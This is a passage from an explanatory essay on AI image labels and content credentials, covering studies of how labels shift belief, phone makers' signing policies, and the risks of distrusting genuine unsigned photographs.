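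Viewers may make a worse mistake if they take a missing label as a sign that the caption is true. A genuine photograph of a 2015 flood should carry no AI label, but it can mislead thousands of people if somebody posts it as today's news. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people from the United States and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-made pictures. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

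Labels slightly helped participants recognise false claims illustrated by AI pictures. They identified 84.9% of these claims as false when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people in the two groups with labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims that came with AI pictures. They seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether the claim was true.

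Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a measure where zero means guessing, the average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it is still a poor result for a policy many people expect to reduce misinformation. Better detection wouldn't fix this, because people who saw only correct labels did no better than those who saw some wrong ones.

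### When a real picture gets an AI label

In 2024 Meta started labelling pictures on its platforms "Made with AI", partly by reading metadata from editing software. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only touched up. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that Meta then replaced it with "AI Info", a tag that links to more details. The new wording is less likely to be false but also less informative, because a viewer who doesn't open the link can't tell whether AI removed a speck of dust or generated the whole scene.

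As with watermark detectors, even rare mistakes can make labels noticeably less reliable. In the example with 1,000 pictures, 120 AI pictures are correctly labelled. If platforms also mistakenly labelled 1% of the 700 human-made pictures, seven of the 127 labelled pictures (6%) would be human-made. If they mistakenly labelled 5%, 35 of the 155 labelled pictures (23%) would be human-made.

Viewers are unlikely to notice labelling mistakes. In *It Works When It Works*, AI labels made people think a human was less involved in making a picture, whether or not AI had made it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held discussions with 18 people, some of whom hadn't realised that a real picture could get an AI label. Half worried more about AI pictures without labels than about real pictures with them. But one discussion group feared that wrong labels on historical photographs could make people doubt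 events such as the Holocaust.

Someone can also cause this mistake deliberately without forging anything. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to change one unimportant detail in a genuine photograph. The tool correctly records that AI edited the picture. If a platform then displays only a general AI label, viewers may dismiss the whole photograph as fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which area changed, along with a thumbnail of the original. If the teacher could see that the edit affected one lamp post and not the floodwater, the attack would probably fail.

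### Signing only AI edits, or signing every photograph

Phone makers differ on which pictures need a record. Samsung's Galaxy S25, launched in January 2025, added Content Credentials to pictures the owner edited with AI but not to ordinary photographs. That August, Samsung extended the feature to its other phones and tablets with recent software, according to SamMobile (2025).

PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025) argues that attaching credentials only to AI-edited pictures, as Samsung does, rewards people for removing the credentials. An AI-edited picture that has lost its credentials looks just like an untouched photograph, which never had any. Samsung also puts a visible watermark on AI-edited pictures, but the viewer can't be sure that nobody cropped it out.

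Google's Pixel 10 signs every JPEG photograph taken with its camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that Google wanted to avoid the implied truth effect, so it divides pictures into those with proof of how they were made and those without, rather than into "AI" and "not AI". Removing the credentials from an AI-edited Pixel photograph only moves it into the group without proof, so a deceiver gains much less by removing them.

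Apple announced a third approach in September 2026, an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode called Reference Image that signs the data from the camera's sensor. Notebookcheck reports that the mode was off by default in a test version of Apple's software. If it is still off by default, it is closer to opt-in registration than to automatic marking.

The table shows what a viewer can conclude about a picture that supposedly came straight from one of these phones.

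| Phone | What it signs | If the picture has a valid signature | If it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Pictures edited with its AI tools | AI changed the picture | It may be an untouched photograph, or someone may have removed the record |
| Google Pixel 10 | Every JPEG from its camera app | The phone's camera took it, and the record may list later edits | Something removed the record, or the picture didn't come from that app |
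| iPhone 18 Pro | Photographs taken in Reference Image mode | The camera's sensor recorded it | The photographer probably didn't use the mode |

A viewer can infer the most from a missing signature under Google's policy, but only if they know which phone took the picture. A stranger's post rarely includes that information, and platforms often strip the credentials anyway.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a photograph shows a real scene, either. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers asked what would happen if someone photographed a screen. A phone could correctly sign a photograph of a monitor displaying ChatGPT's image of a flooded harbour.

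### Genuine pictures without a signature

In PetaPixel's ideal world, every real photograph has a signature and viewers distrust any picture without one. Stripping AI marks would then be pointless, but the distrust would be unfair to anyone whose genuine photographs lacked a signature.

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and the other 700 are genuine photographs. If 90% of the photographs have a camera signature, 70 don't. A viewer who ignores AI marks and distrusts every unsigned picture will be right about the 300 AI pictures and wrong about those 70 photographs. About 81% of the unsigned pictures (300 of 370) would be AI-made, which is a reason to check an unsigned picture but not enough to reject it.

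The 70 wouldn't be a random sample of photographers. WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) warns that people may trust one journalist's picture and doubt another's because only the first had access to the right tools. Courts might dismiss evidence of human rights abuses because it lacks signed metadata. People who criticise the powerful might have to choose between attaching information that could expose them and having a platform hide their posts.

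Software could spread this distrust more widely than individual viewers would. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that systems can use C2PA metadata as a signal of trustworthiness, and that its absence can count against a file. A platform that ranked posts this way could show an unsigned picture to fewer people even if no one had judged it fake.

People dismissed genuine footage long before generative AI. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that WITNESS began developing tools for verifiable photographs about fifteen years ago, partly because people were calling real footage from Syria fake. Better signing tools would have helped the people filming only if they owned them and could use them safely.

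Google has reduced the danger to anonymous photographers by giving each picture taken on a Pixel 10 a new key and certificate, so nobody can use the signatures to link one photograph to another. People with older phones don't have this protection.

Suspicion that a picture is AI-made can already hurt a news outlet. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI picture. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed a picture was AI-made were about ten percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Some of them may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference.

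WITNESS argues that viewers shouldn't automatically discredit content that lacks a verifiable origin. Young and colleagues agree, and suggest that if people become more sceptical of unsigned pictures, checking tools could state that they can't establish where a picture came from. That would be more accurate than a blank result, which viewers may interpret however they like.

The calculation supports this advice, provided viewers use the right signing rate. If only 5% of genuine photographs from a poor region arrive signed, 665 of 700 have no signature, and an unsigned picture from there is AI-made about 31% of the time (300/965), barely more than the 30% the viewer started with. A teacher who applied the 90% rate from richer countries would put the figure at 81% and probably reject a real photograph. For a picture from a ten-year-old phone, a missing signature is no evidence of AI, and the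 teacher would learn more by looking for other pictures of the same flood.
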